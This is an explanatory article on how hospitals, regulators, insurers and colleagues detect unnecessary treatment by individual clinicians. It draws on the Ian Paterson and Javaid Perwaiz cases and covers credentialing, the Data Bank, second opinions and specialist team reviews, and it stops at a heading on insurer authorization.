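# How clinical oversight detects unnecessary treatment by individual practitioners

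## What unnecessary treatment is and who checks for it

Unnecessary treatment is treatment whose expected benefit to the patient, on the facts available at the time, did not outweigh its expected harm. Usually the indication, the clinical finding that justifies a treatment, is missing or inadequate. Examples are a mastectomy (the removal of a breast) for a woman who has neither cancer nor a raised risk of it, and a stent in an artery that has barely narrowed. Clinical oversight, the set of arrangements meant to catch such cases, covers the licensing of doctors, a hospital's decisions about who may operate there, the review of cases by colleagues, the scrutiny of bills and the handling of complaints.

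These arrangements can fail for years. Ian Paterson, an English breast surgeon, worked for more than a decade in the National Health Service (NHS, the public system) and in private hospitals despite concerns about his competence and conduct (Iacobucci, 2020, *Rogue breast surgeon Ian Paterson*). After a court convicted him of wounding with intent, the government set up the Paterson Inquiry (2020) to find out how this had happened.

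### Where the line falls

The definition refers to the facts available at the time to exclude hindsight, so the outcome alone can't clear or condemn a clinician. If a surgeon removes an appendix because the patient has textbook symptoms, the treatment was necessary even if the appendix turns out to be healthy. Removing a gallbladder for no good reason is still unnecessary when the surgeon happens to find an early tumour.

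Published definitions of overuse differ slightly. *Evidence for overuse of medical services around the world* (Brownlee, Chalkidou and colleagues, 2017) counts a service as overuse when its potential for harm exceeds its potential for benefit. The Institute of Medicine's definition, quoted in *Setting a research agenda for medical overuse*, also includes care whose benefit only equals its risk. The Institute's wording seems better for such cases, since nobody should have to prove harm before asking why an operation took place.

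Neither version is easy to apply. Brownlee and colleagues place services along a continuum, with insulin for type 1 diabetes near one end and treatments that nobody should receive at the other. They put most services in a grey zone between, where the evidence is thin or the balance of benefit and harm varies from patient to patient. Patients also weigh the same trade-off differently, so an operation can be right for one person and wrong for another with an identical scan. An accusation against an individual clinician is well supported when the case lies well outside the grey zone, and becomes weaker the further the case falls inside it.

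Necessary treatment done badly is a separate problem. *Understanding healthcare efficiency*, a review of terminology, calls it misuse, meaning that an appropriate service was applied wrongly and a preventable complication followed. One surgeon can do both. The Independent reported that Paterson told some women they had cancer when they did not, and that he performed an unofficial operation of his own invention, which left breast tissue behind, on some women who did have cancer. Bad surgery tends to show up eventually in the results, as an infection or a cancer that comes back, but an unnecessary operation on a healthy person may go very well because healthy people recover quickly.

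Overuse that a whole profession shares is harder to separate out. *Arthroscopic subacromial decompression versus placebo surgery for subacromial pain syndrome* (Kanto, Bäck and colleagues, 2025) reports a ten-year follow-up of patients from three Finnish hospitals. Surgeons had given 59 of them a common keyhole operation that shaves away bone and soft tissue at the top of the shoulder, and 63 a placebo operation in which they only looked inside the joint. On a 100-point pain scale, patients who had the real operation scored 1.5 points better at rest and 3.2 points better on movement. The researchers had set 15 points as the smallest difference that would matter to a patient, and the confidence intervals ruled out a benefit that large. Yet surgeons in England perform nearly 30,000 of these operations a year, and some guidelines, including NHS England's, endorse them for patients whose symptoms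 persist after other treatment.

If the trial is right, a great many of those operations are unnecessary by this definition. But the surgeon doing them follows official guidance and practises like everyone else in the department, so comparing surgeons with one another will not single anyone out. The remedy, if there is one, is to change the guidance.

Experts can also accept a trial's result but disagree about which patients it applies to. HealthDay's *Partial meniscectomy for degenerative tear shows no benefit at 10 years* (2026) reports that another Finnish trial, of 146 patients, found trimming a worn meniscus (a pad of cartilage in the knee) no better than sham surgery after ten years. British knee surgeons replied in BASK's *Summary Statement to Guardian Article* (2026) that the trial had excluded people with injury-related tears or a knee that truly locks, the patients whom surgery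 most clearly helps. If both claims are true, whether a particular knee operation was necessary depends on whether the patient had an injury or a locking knee, and the main evidence for that is often the surgeon's notes.

### Three forms, with invented examples

When an individual clinician gives unnecessary treatment, they may have falsified the finding used to justify it. For example, a cardiologist sees a coronary artery narrowed by about 30% on an X-ray film, writes "80%" in the report and inserts a stent. The stent looks justified based on the report, so a reviewer can detect the problem only by checking the source evidence (the scans, tissue and test results themselves, rather than the treating clinician's description of them).

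In other cases the finding is real but falls below the accepted threshold for treatment. Suppose a surgeon correctly records a 4.2 cm bulge in the main artery of a man's abdomen and operates the next week. In men, surgeons generally monitor such a bulge with scans until it reaches about 5.5 cm, because below that size the operation is more likely to hurt the patient than the bulge is to burst. Anyone who knows the threshold can spot this in the notes, but the surgeon can argue that the bulge had an awkward shape or that the man could not sleep for worry. Sometimes the surgeon will be right, which is why panels of experts have drawn up formal ratings of appropriateness for many procedures.

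A practitioner may also warn a patient about a risk that does not exist. For example, a scan and biopsy both confirm that a woman's breast lump is harmless, but her surgeon tells her that it will turn into cancer if it stays. She asks to have it removed, and the surgeon accurately writes "benign lump, patient requests removal". The scan, biopsy and notes all agree, because the surgeon made the false claim in a conversation that only the patient heard, and she had no reason to doubt it.

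### Intent and error

Suppose the cardiologist who reported the 30% narrowing as 80% honestly misread the film, perhaps because he was poorly trained or in a hurry. The patient still has the same stent and faces the same risks from it, and the reported narrowing is still 50 percentage points greater than the film shows.

Criminal courts have to consider the doctor's intent. In England, the offence of wounding with intent requires proof that the defendant meant to cause really serious harm, and Paterson received a 20-year sentence for it. American prosecutors more often charge doctors with defrauding whoever paid, and must then prove that the doctor acted knowingly. Becker's ASC's *Tennessee physician convicted in $41M fraud case* describes the conviction of a Memphis physician whose clinic performed more than 15,000 hysteroscopies with biopsy (a camera examination of the womb, with a tissue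 sample) on 5,559 patients. He was convicted on six counts of healthcare fraud and 34 counts concerning the instruments. The verdict establishes that he committed fraud, but not which of the 15,000 procedures patients needed. Before a verdict, even the fraud is unproven, as with the federal charges over allegedly unnecessary arterial surgery in Los Angeles that Asperin and Graciette (2026) report in *Federal crackdown uncovers $135M Medicare surgery fraud scheme in Los Angeles*.

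People who run a detection system have to ask whether the evidence supported the treatment, but they don't need to establish the practitioner's motive. If a film contradicts its report, that is reason enough to pull the next twenty films, whatever the explanation. Requiring reviewers to establish a motive first would probably make them slower to speak, because a colleague will point out a mismatch long before he will call someone a liar.

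Intent still affects how well a check works. A reviewer who knows the subject can catch an honest mistake by reading the clinician's notes, but a clinician who deceives writes notes that will survive a reading. A check that relies on the clinician's own account may therefore work quite well against error but hardly at all against deceit. Because reviewers don't know in advance which they are dealing with, it is safer to look at the source evidence. Intent also affects whether a clinician is retrained or is dismissed and reported to the police.

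### One patient, from referral to payment

In another version of the example, the surgeon tells the woman with the harmless lump that it is cancer and that she needs a mastectomy. Her insurer will pay for it.

The family doctor who refers her knows her history, has felt the lump, and will later receive a letter with the surgeon's conclusions. But the letter gives only the surgeon's account, and one family doctor probably sends any one surgeon too few patients a year to notice a pattern.

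The hospital checks the surgeon's training, record and conduct (credentialing), then grants permission to perform stated procedures there (privileges). It also keeps the operating lists, complaints, incident reports, scans and pathology, so its managers could assemble a fuller picture than anyone else involved. But they have a financial reason not to, because consultants (senior specialists) bring private hospitals most of their business, as Rowland (2020) points out in *The Paterson inquiry is a missed opportunity to tackle systemic patient safety*. Rowland cites a market study's estimate that consultants at one London hospital each brought in an average of £380,000 of revenue a year. According to Iacobucci, the Paterson inquiry heard that hospitals had not looked closely enough at his procedures to make sure that he was qualified and permitted to do them.

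Each colleague has only part of the evidence. The radiologist who read the scan knows that the lump looked harmless but may never learn that the patient had an operation. The theatre nurse knows about the operation but has not seen the scan. A second surgeon who covers the clinic for a week could see both, but only for a few patients. Speaking up also carries risks, or appears to. The medical regulator later investigated four doctors who had raised concerns about Paterson. *Inquiry labels the healthcare system as dysfunctional at almost every level*, a commentary by the law firm Lester Aldridge, notes that their complaints were not the direct cause of the investigations, but that other staff probably concluded otherwise.

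The pathologist examines the biopsy and, later, the removed breast, and can say with more authority than anyone else whether cancer was there. Finding no cancer in the breast does not necessarily mean the surgery was unnecessary, because the biopsy may have removed all of a tiny tumour, or the woman may have chosen preventive surgery. To rule out these explanations, the pathologist needs the earlier biopsy report and some idea of what the surgeon told the patient.

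Then the bill goes to the insurer, with one code for the diagnosis and another for the procedure. An insurer can do something that no single hospital can, which is to compare the surgeon's claims from every hospital where its members go. Its weakness is that the codes come from the surgeon's side. Kim and Fendrick (2025), in *Projected Savings From Reducing Low-Value Services in Medicare*, warn that rules based on claims invite this sort of gaming: a head scan for fainting can go onto the bill as a head scan for a fall. (Medicare is the American federal insurance programme, mainly for people aged 65 and over.)

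The regulator that licenses the surgeon usually learns of a case when somebody complains or a hospital refers it. It can connect complaints from different hospitals and restrict the surgeon's work in all of them, but it does not routinely receive scans or notes. Paterson's registration became subject to conditions in July 2011, according to the *Kennedy Report*, an earlier review of his NHS work.

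The patient is present throughout, and she may be the only person besides the surgeon who knows what he said. But she does not know the biopsy result unless somebody explains it to her clearly, and a woman who believes that a surgeon has saved her life does not complain about him. The pathologist's report and her memory of the consultation would together be enough to expose the surgeon, but she and the pathologist normally never meet.

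### Who does what in three countries

The United States, the United Kingdom and Ireland all divide these duties among a licensing body, an inspecting body, the hospital and the payer.

| | United States | United Kingdom | Ireland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licenses doctors | State medical boards | General Medical Council (GMC) | Medical Council |
| Inspects or accredits hospitals | State agencies and private accreditors, chiefly the Joint Commission | Care Quality Commission (CQC) in England; separate bodies in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland | Health Information and Quality Authority (HIQA) |
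| Decides what a doctor may do in a hospital | The hospital, through privileges | The NHS employer; private hospitals, through "practising privileges" | The public employer; private hospitals, through privileges |
| Pays | Medicare, Medicaid (for people on low incomes), private insurers, patients | The NHS; insurers and patients for private care | The Health Service Executive; insurers and patients for private care |

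The payer plays a larger part in the American cases. Doctors there commonly bill for each service, so a federal programme has a record of every procedure it paid for, and billing it for an operation the doctor knows is unnecessary is also a false claim on public money. NHS consultants are salaried, which removes some of the motive for overtreatment but also the individual bills that might have exposed it. Hospitals still record the treatment they provide.

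Many British consultants also work in private hospitals, where responsibility for their work is less clear. The Independent described practising privileges as a system that lets doctors work in a private hospital with little corporate responsibility for their actions, and the Paterson Inquiry asked the government to close this gap urgently. The inquiry also found that the NHS and the private sector had not communicated fully with each other about Paterson. In a recommendation reproduced by the charity Patient Safety Learning, it said that a hospital with concerns about a clinician should pass them to any other provider where the clinician works. In its response to the inquiry, the CQC said it now required hospitals to strengthen their oversight of clinical care. The hospitals check their surgeons, and CQC inspectors look at whether they have a way of doing so.

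Ireland's arrangement resembles England's, but nearly half the population holds private health insurance, so insurers there have records on a much larger share of patients. HIQA's remit covered public hospitals but not private ones until legislation of 2023 extended it.

### How common it is, and among how many clinicians

The Lown Institute's *Older adults get unnecessary back surgeries at an alarming rate*, published in October 2025, estimates from three years of Medicare claims that older Americans had more than 200,000 unnecessary back operations, costing $1.9 billion. The institute, a think tank, counted a spinal fusion (joining two or more vertebrae) or a laminectomy (removing part of one) as overuse when the patient had low-back pain and none of a list of other diagnoses, such as a herniated disc, an injury or pain from a trapped nerve. It also counted most operations to treat spinal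 fractures caused by osteoporosis. Fierce Healthcare's *Medicare spent $1.9B on unnecessary back surgeries over 3 years, report finds* reports that average overuse across hospitals was 13% for fusion and laminectomy and 10% for the fracture operation.

A total like this could come from thousands of surgeons who each do a few doubtful operations or from a few hundred who do little else. The institute partly broke it down and found that 10% of physicians accounted for 60% of the fusion and laminectomy overuse. Becker's *Unnecessary spine cases cost Medicare $2B over 3 years* reports, from another edition of the analysis, that a single physician was behind most of the cases at the hospital with the highest rate. But a physician's share of the total doesn't show what proportion of their operations were unnecessary, since a very busy surgeon with ordinary habits will also contribute many cases.

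Providing a large share of low-value care does not amount to misconduct. In *Primary Care Physician Characteristics and Low-Value Care Provision in Japan*, Miyawaki, Mafi and colleagues (2025) found that a tenth of the doctors in their sample provided nearly half of the low-value care. Most of that care was cough medicine and antibiotics for colds, which looks much more like habit than fraud. They had to limit their main analysis to doctors who practised alone, because the database did not identify which doctor in a group practice had provided what.

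The larger problem with the back-surgery figure is that it relies on diagnosis codes alone, without scans to confirm them. It includes justified operations if the surgeon's office forgot to code the herniated disc. It also gives an overuse rate of zero to a surgeon who falsely records a herniated disc for every patient, because the codes make each operation look justified.

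## How a clinician keeps permission to practise despite warnings

A surgeon whose false records get past the insurers still needs a hospital to let him operate, unless he owns an operating theatre. Hospitals make this decision through credentialing. Because it happens before his first operation there, it can in principle prevent harm that later checks can only discover. But the hospital reviews a doctor's history rather than his current patients, so it mostly catches doctors whom another institution has already caught, and then only if it hears about the earlier case and acts.

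### From application to renewal

A doctor applying to practise at an American hospital first lists his training, licences, insurers and previous hospitals, and the procedures he wants to perform. He must also answer questions about his past, such as whether any hospital has ever refused, suspended or ended his privileges. Hospital staff check his answers with the medical school, the licensing board and the earlier hospitals. They also search national databases for past sanctions and collect references from doctors who have worked with him.

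The head of the relevant department reads the file and gives an opinion. A committee of the hospital's doctors then makes a recommendation, and the governing board decides. If the committee wants to turn a doctor down, he can usually ask for a hearing. If the board approves him, the hospital repeats a shorter version of the process every two or three years. By then it should have its own evidence, including complaints, complications and lawsuits.

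References are weak evidence, because the applicant picks most of his referees and a former hospital that fears a lawsuit may confirm only the dates he worked there. Some of the colleagues who judge the file compete with the applicant for patients and would gain from keeping him out, while others may be his friends. Hospitals are even more inclined to approve a renewal, because by then the doctor has patients, an income and perhaps a lawyer, and a hospital that refused would have to explain what has changed since it last approved him.

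### What the National Practitioner Data Bank records

American doctors who lost their hospital privileges in one state could once move to another and omit this from their applications. Congress responded by creating the National Practitioner Data Bank, a confidential federal register that opened in 1990. Patients cannot look up their doctors in it, but hospitals must consult it when a doctor applies for privileges and at least every two years afterwards.

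Licensing boards must report disciplinary action to the Data Bank, and insurers must report payments they make to settle malpractice claims against individual practitioners. A hospital must report a decision that restricts or removes a doctor's privileges for more than 30 days, if the reason is competence or conduct that could harm patients. It must also report a doctor who gives up privileges while under investigation, or in return for not being investigated.

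Suppose a chief of surgery suspects that a colleague's hysterectomies (removals of the womb) are unnecessary. The hospital does not have to report a 30-day suspension, and it generally does not have to report asking another surgeon to watch him operate, if that surgeon has no power to stop him. If the chief speaks to him privately and he resigns before anyone opens an investigation, he also leaves with no report on his record. Both sides have reason to prefer this, because the hospital avoids a hearing and possibly a lawsuit, and the surgeon keeps his reputation. Patients at his next hospital are then exposed to the same risk. A malpractice settlement can also go unreported if the patient drops the doctor from the suit and the hospital pays in its own name.

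These gaps all involve hospitals that took some action. The Data Bank holds decisions, so if a hospital receives complaints about a doctor for years and never acts on them, other hospitals that check the Data Bank will find nothing from that hospital.

### How Javaid Perwaiz got in

Javaid Perwaiz, an obstetrician and gynaecologist with his own practice in Chesapeake, Virginia, operated at Chesapeake Regional Medical Center from 1984 until his arrest in November 2019. In November 2020 a federal court convicted him on 52 counts of healthcare fraud and false statements. About 38 of the counts concerned procedures at the hospital, including unnecessary hysterectomies, according to *United States v. Chesapeake Regional Medical Center*, a U.S. Department of Justice notice for victims. He is serving a 59-year sentence, which an appeals court affirmed, according to Arnold & Porter's *doj indicts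 hospital for healthcare fraud* (2025).

Perwaiz's conviction establishes what he did. Most of the detail about what the hospital knew comes from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Indictment* (2025), in which a grand jury charged the hospital itself. The indictment quotes many emails and letters, but no trial has tested its allegations.

According to the indictment, Perwaiz applied for privileges at Chesapeake in September 1983. Earlier that year Maryview Hospital, in nearby Portsmouth, had ended his privileges for unnecessary gynaecological surgery, including hysterectomies on about a dozen patients, some of them young women who could still have had children. Maryview told Chesapeake's president about this in December. Chesapeake's surgery department noted the Maryview suspension for "unnecessary surgery" and declared Perwaiz unacceptable, but the hospital granted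 him privileges in April 1984.

The Data Bank did not exist yet, but it could have added little, because the earlier hospital had made a formal finding and passed it on, and the department that best understood the work had drawn the obvious conclusion. The process failed at the last step, when somebody overruled the department for reasons that remain unclear. Later in 1984 the Virginia Board of Medicine, which licenses doctors in the state, also considered Perwaiz's conduct at Maryview. It censured him for poor documentation and for a sexual relationship with a patient, but he kept his licence.

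Chesapeake renewed his privileges about every two years after that, roughly 17 times in all. The last renewal came around June 2019, five months before his arrest. The indictment describes a renewal file that still contained the Maryview suspension, along with a conviction for tax fraud. The hospital's credentialing records also included notes on malpractice suits over his operations there. In one suit, from 2014, a patient alleged that he had tricked her into surgery by falsely telling her that cancer was imminent. Renewal is supposed to bring old and new information together, and by this account it did, but the hospital kept approving him.

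### The colleague who objected

The tax case gave the hospital another chance to end its association with Perwaiz. Among other things, he had claimed that a Ferrari was an ultrasound machine so that he could deduct its cost. He pleaded guilty to two felony counts, and the Board of Medicine revoked his licence in April 1996. In June, the board held a hearing on whether to reinstate it.

The hospital's president wrote to the Board in support of Perwaiz. The indictment alleges that the letter included a "physician profitability" analysis, which showed that the hospital had charged more than $760,000 for Perwaiz's surgery in 1995 and made a profit of over $400 per case. Profitability is poor evidence that a surgeon should keep his licence, since a surgeon who operates on healthy women is likely to be profitable too.

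Another local gynaecologist, whom the indictment calls W.R., gave the Board the opposite advice. He estimated that about two thirds of the operations on Perwaiz's patients were unnecessary. He described frequent surgery on young women with minor problems, repeated operations on the same patients and recurring surgery for benign cysts. He said four other doctors in his practice shared his concerns. The Board reinstated Perwaiz in July, with conditions.

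According to the indictment, the hospital's executive committee then discussed W.R.'s testimony as "a behavioral issue" and demanded that he supply data and medical records to support it. He declined, on a lawyer's advice and because of patient confidentiality. The committee wrote that his remarks were likely to harm the hospital's interests and warned him not to repeat them. It opened a peer review of him rather than of Perwaiz, and demanded that he apologise to the president, which he did. In November the hospital formally reprimanded him for failing to take part in the review.

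The committee had some reason to be suspicious, since W.R. presumably competed with Perwaiz for patients and had estimated "two thirds" without examining every case. But the hospital could have checked the claim itself. Perwaiz did all his inpatient surgery at Chesapeake, so the hospital already had the charts and could have asked an outside gynaecologist to read thirty of them.

W.R. tried again in December 1997, this time writing to the hospital and enclosing an operating schedule on which Perwaiz had seven cases back to back in one day. No patient was older than 44, and one, aged 22, was having both ovaries removed. The indictment alleges that a registered nurse reviewed four of the seven cases. In one, Perwaiz had given an abscess as the reason for surgery, but the pathology showed none. The nurse's review addressed neither this discrepancy nor the fact that another patient was having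 her seventh operation by Perwaiz in six years. In May 1998 the hospital told W.R. that he should not have shown the schedule to an outsider.

If the allegation is accurate, comparing the stated reason for one operation with the pathology report would have given the hospital evidence against that operation 21 years before the arrest. WTKR's *Lawyers in massive Perwaiz lawsuit fight for hospital documents* reports that lawyers for former patients say they have still not seen the result of the nurse's review.

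### What the staff could see

Perwaiz examined women in his own office, diagnosed them, chose the operation, performed it and wrote the record. Anyone who later checked the record was therefore reading his account of his own decision. The indictment alleges that the hospital made this easier by letting him avoid its electronic records, which almost every other doctor there used. It also alleges that he changed documents. In one patient's notes he had given pain as the reason for surgery, but she told a nurse who telephoned before the operation that she had none. He later crossed out that reason and wrote that her womb had slipped out of position.

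Perwaiz did most of his surgery on Saturdays, when he had a reserved block of time and often performed as many as ten operations. The hospital required at least 48 hours' notice for non-emergency surgery, but it routinely let him book late on Friday afternoon. His scheduler said he wanted patients to have no time to change their minds, and Perwaiz remarked, "If you do it too long out, they don't show up." With more notice, patients might have asked another doctor. Patients testified at his trial that he had falsely told them they had cancer and needed surgery at once.

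Other people at the hospital came across pieces of the pattern. According to the indictment:

- Surgical nurses met patients who did not know which operation they were about to have, or why.
- Labour nurses saw forms with two due dates in different handwriting. The later addition made it look as if a woman had reached 39 weeks, before which doctors should not induce labour without a medical reason.
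- Specialists in newborn care treated so many babies whom he had delivered early that they called such a baby a "Perwaiz special".
- Two nurses reviewed the paperwork for weekend operations, and one of them estimated that about 90% of his charts lacked adequate support for the surgery.

None of these observations proves that a particular hysterectomy was unnecessary. A patient may misunderstand an operation that was justified, and the records of a necessary operation may be terrible. A labour nurse also had no reason to know what the weekend reviewers thought of the surgeon's notes. Colleagues usually face this difficulty, because each of them sees only a few cases or one part of the care in many.

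But it explains less here than it might, because several of these people reported what they had seen. By prosecutors' account, some of the reports reached the chief medical officer or other senior managers. Managers with the authority to suspend Perwaiz therefore had information from several sources, but they did not suspend him. The newborn specialists went to management in about 2008 or 2009. Around the same time, the hospital made Perwaiz its chief of obstetrics, which put him in charge of a department that might otherwise have scrutinised him. In 2018 a labour nurse said she thought he was changing due dates for his own convenience, and a manager reprimanded her for saying "a negative thing about one of our best doctors".

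After Perwaiz's arrest, two insurers, Anthem and Optima, compared his surgery rates with those of his peers. The indictment cites the resulting estimate that about 80% of his surgery between 2015 and 2019 was unnecessary. W.R.'s figure was also an estimate, but this one comes from a separate source, covers a period two decades later, and is at least as unfavourable to Perwaiz.

### What his operations were worth

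Between 2010 and 2019 the hospital received about $18.5 million from public and private insurers for procedures that Perwaiz performed there. It earned a fee for the operating theatre and the bed whether or not the patient needed the operation. If managers had investigated him, they would have offended a busy surgeon even if they found nothing, and if they found unnecessary operations, the hospital would have lost his business and might have had to repay what it had already collected.

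Perwaiz seems to have known his value to the hospital. The indictment alleges that in November 2016, during a dispute over how he booked his operations, he met the interim chief executive and threatened to take his patients elsewhere. The hospital's figures had recently placed him among its "top ten" performers, ahead of some practices with several doctors.

Medicare keeps a list of major operations for which patients must stay in hospital for at least 24 hours, and hysterectomies were on it. Booking one as an inpatient case meant asking the insurer for authorisation and often sending detailed clinical records. Perwaiz kept booking these operations as outpatient cases, which attracted less scrutiny. The hospital lost money on some of them because insurers refused to pay or paid a lower rate. Staff complained for years, and in January 2017 an insurance manager pointed out that a proper request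 might have led the insurer's medical director to review one of the cases. Senior managers tightened the written policy but continued to let him ignore it.

Becker's Hospital Review's *Virginia hospital indicted for fraud tied to unnecessary surgeries* reports that Jessica Aber, then the US attorney for the district, alleged that the hospital had placed "profits over patient care". The 1996 letter and the 2016 threat support her allegation. But money can't be a complete explanation, because Maryview presumably earned fees from Perwaiz's operations too, and it removed him. In a 2017 email, a Chesapeake director wrote that no other facility would let him book as he did. Less calculating explanations for some of the inaction include the president's friendship with Perwaiz, the gifts and cheques he gave to favoured staff, and the unpleasantness of confronting a man who, according to the indictment,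 once spat on a director who tried.

### The case against the hospital

In January 2025 the grand jury charged the hospital itself with healthcare fraud and conspiracy to defraud the United States. Prosecutors rarely charge a hospital. They usually pursue the doctor or individual managers, or sue the hospital for the money. The hospital pleaded not guilty and called the case "unfounded and an excessive overreach" in a statement quoted in *Feds charge Virginia hospital in 'rare' fraud case* (Becker's ASC Review).

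The hospital argued in its *Reply in Support of Its Motion to Dismiss* that Perwaiz had never been its agent or employee. It also told Virginia Business, in response to a civil suit, that he had acted "without the knowledge of the organization".

Perwaiz may well never have been an employee, since a doctor with privileges typically runs his own practice and sends his own bills. But his employment status is irrelevant to credentialing, because the hospital chose to grant and renew his privileges. The claim about what the hospital knew is harder to assess. Many of the emails in the indictment concern booking, billing and poor notes, and a manager could have known about all of this without concluding that the operations were unnecessary. The chief medical officer at the time of the arrest wrote afterwards that Perwaiz "wasn't high on our radar". That is more plausible for a manager who arrived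 in 2017 than for an institution that had heard about unnecessary surgery from Maryview in 1983 and from W.R. in 1996 and 1997.

The court refused two motions to dismiss the charges, and the hospital's appeal was pending in January 2026, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of Virginia's *Media Advisory- Chesapeake Regional Medical Center (CRMC) Case Updates*. Federal law excludes a hospital from Medicare and other federal programmes if it is convicted of defrauding them. A healthcare lawyer told WVTF's *Chesapeake Regional faces fraud charges* (2026) that exclusion usually forces a hospital to close. Both sides therefore had reasons to avoid a trial, since a conviction could have closed a hospital that the city's patients still needed.

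They settled on a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors hold the charges back and eventually drop them if the defendant meets certain conditions. The two sides filed it on 23 October 2026. The U.S. Department of Justice lists its terms:

- The hospital must admit certain facts.
- It must retain an independent monitor to make changes to its compliance arrangements and other practices.
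- It must pay $6.4 million in restitution to Medicare, Medicaid and other health programmes.
- It must set up a $12.8 million fund for patients whose records show that Perwaiz performed procedures on them there. The fund covers costs such as medical procedures and therapy, but not emotional distress.

The two payments total about $19.2 million, slightly more than the hospital received for his procedures between 2010 and 2019. This looks like a modest deterrent, because a hospital that expects only a small chance of getting caught loses little by waiting. Legal fees, the monitor and the civil suits will add to the hospital's costs.

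The hospital has admitted less than the indictment alleges. Hagen (2026) reports in *Chesapeake Regional Medical Center reaches agreement with prosecutors* that the hospital accepted a role in Perwaiz's crimes. In a statement described in WTKR's *Consumer protection claims move forward in Chesapeake Regional civil lawsuit*, the hospital accepted responsibility for its "past role" relating to his practices and expressed sorrow to the women and their families. Neither wording identifies which of the prosecutors' allegations the hospital concedes. The profitability letter, the reprimand of W.R. and the nurse's review of four cases therefore remain allegations, except where the agreed facts cover them.

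Those facts may matter in the state court, where 1,040 former patients are suing the hospital, partly for granting Perwaiz privileges and keeping him on. Their lawyer, Victoria Wickman, told WTKR that prosecutors could revive the charges if the hospital contradicted its admissions in that court. The hospital argues that many of the claims were filed too late, because news coverage between 2019 and 2021 should have alerted the women to its possible involvement. Wickman replies that those articles were about Perwaiz, and that nobody reading them would have guessed what the hospital knew.

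## Requiring a second judgment before treatment

According to the indictment, Perwaiz's late bookings left his patients almost no time to ask another doctor. Some health systems and insurers require a second judgment before treatment. They may send the patient to an independent surgeon, have a team of specialists discuss the case, or require the doctor to get the insurer's approval in advance (prior authorization). Each method can prevent an unnecessary operation, but they differ greatly in how much of the evidence the reviewers see.

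### An independent surgeon

In a second-opinion programme, a patient whose surgeon has recommended a non-emergency operation sees another specialist before having it. This consultant examines her, asks about her symptoms and looks at whatever test results the first surgeon or the patient supplies. Programmes usually barred consultants from doing the operation themselves, so that they could not profit by taking over the patient. A consultant could not overrule the first surgeon, and the patient chose between the two views.

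An examination like this makes it hard for a dishonest surgeon to justify unnecessary treatment. If a surgeon tells a woman that a harmless lump will become cancer, she can repeat this to the consultant, who can read the biopsy report and correct the claim. But the consultant needs the report itself, and may start from the same false finding if given only a letter from the first surgeon.

*Effects of screening by consultants on recommended elective surgical procedures* (McCarthy and Widmer, 1974) covers 1,356 patients from union health plans in New York. One group had to get a second opinion before surgery, while the other could choose to. The consultants did not confirm the need for surgery in 17.6% of the compulsory group and 30.4% of the voluntary group. Patients who volunteer for a second opinion often have doubts already, so the compulsory group's rate is probably more representative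 of ordinary surgery.

In 1976 a U.S. House subcommittee applied a similar rate to about 14 million operations a year and concluded that surgeons had performed 2.4 million unnecessary operations in 1974, which cost nearly $4 billion and caused 11,900 deaths. The subcommittee assumed that any operation a second opinion did not confirm was unnecessary, which does not follow.

Suppose that of 200 patients, 100 clearly need surgery and 100 are borderline cases in which a competent surgeon is as likely to operate as not. The first surgeon recommends 150 operations, including 50 of the borderline ones. A second surgeon with the same habits will turn down about 25 of those 50, so 17% of the 150 recommendations are not confirmed, which is very close to the rate McCarthy and Widmer found. If the surgeons swap places, the rate stays the same. Neither is dishonest or incompetent, and no one could tell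 from the rate which of them was right about any patient.

Consultants may also withhold confirmation because they want another test, would try physiotherapy first or prefer a different operation. Sometimes they are wrong. Confirmation is weak evidence that an operation is needed when the whole profession shares a mistaken belief, as it may about the shoulder operation that did no better than placebo. The non-confirmation rate also does not count doubtful operations that surgeons never proposed because they knew a colleague would review them.

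Later evaluations examined whether the programmes saved more than they cost, since some patients went ahead with surgery that the consultant had not confirmed. *The Efficacy of Second-Opinion Consultation Programs* (Ruchlin, Finkel and McCarthy, 1982) estimated that a compulsory programme saved about $2.60 for each dollar it cost. Finkel and McCarthy had worked on the earlier studies of these programmes, so they were not independent evaluators. A literature review, *The Cost and Value of Second Surgical Opinion Programs* (Lindsey and Newhouse, 1990), found the evidence on savings inconclusive. Even well-established savings would not show whether the patients were better off without their operations.

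### A team of specialists

At a multidisciplinary team meeting, clinicians from several specialties discuss a patient's treatment. For cancer, the team typically includes a surgeon, an oncologist, a radiologist and a pathologist. Most members have never examined the patient, who usually does not attend. The treating clinician describes the case, and in a well-run meeting the radiologist shows the scans and the pathologist reports on the tissue. The team then recommends a plan, which the patient can refuse. The treating clinician can generally depart from the plan but may have to explain why.

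Multidisciplinary teams often change treatment plans, but the rate varies widely. *The Effects of Multidisciplinary Team Meetings on Clinical Practice*, a systematic review of cancer meetings, lists studies in which the team changed between 1.6% and 42.7% of plans. Some of this variation depends on who refers the cases. *The effect of multidisciplinary team care on cancer management* describes a large American institution that discussed 269 patients diagnosed elsewhere and changed the treatment of 44% of those with bladder cancer and 36% of those with kidney cancer. Teams also tend to change more plans when the presenting doctor has less experience.

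Most changes that multidisciplinary teams make to treatment plans do not prevent unnecessary treatment. *The Effects of Multidisciplinary Team Meetings on Clinical Practice* describes a colorectal study in which the team changed 12.9% of plans, mostly to a non-surgical treatment. About three in ten of the changes, or roughly 4% of the cases discussed, were to no treatment at all. A team can also add treatment, such as chemotherapy before an operation.

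There is less evidence outside cancer, but *Impact of regional multi-disciplinary team on the management of complex urogynaecology conditions* describes a team that met to review the care of women with complicated bladder and pelvic problems. The team changed 25 of 60 management plans, including 12 of the 28 that involved surgery. The researchers lost track of 23 patients, so it is hard to say how many of the new plans were better.

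A cancer meeting can only help patients who are on its list. If the surgeon chooses which cases to present, he can leave out a woman with a harmless lump. She may not be listed anyway, because the meeting has no reason to discuss a patient whose lump is recorded as benign. A hospital could avoid relying on the surgeon by drawing up the list from operating-theatre bookings.

The timing of the review also matters. In a rectal cancer study, the team changed 32.4% of plans at the first discussion but only 6.3% when it met after surgery. Part of this drop is expected because fewer decisions remain after surgery, but by then the team can no longer decide whether to operate.

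Even when specialists meet before treatment begins, they may hear only the treating clinician's summary. If the clinician wrongly says that a biopsy showed cancer and nobody checks the pathology report, the specialists can agree on treatment for a disease the patient does not have. *Tumour boards and their quality of structures, processes, and team performance* cites a study in which teams changed treatment in 72.2% of cases, mainly because radiologists had looked at the scans again. Teams relying on the original scan reports would presumably have missed many of those changes.

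Breast team meetings at Paterson's NHS hospital did not stop him. In Ireland, an inquiry is examining children's hip operations. The clinical director Okafor (2025) wrote that all proposed surgery for one hip disorder there now goes first to a cross-hospital meeting that two international surgeons attend.

### The insurer's permission

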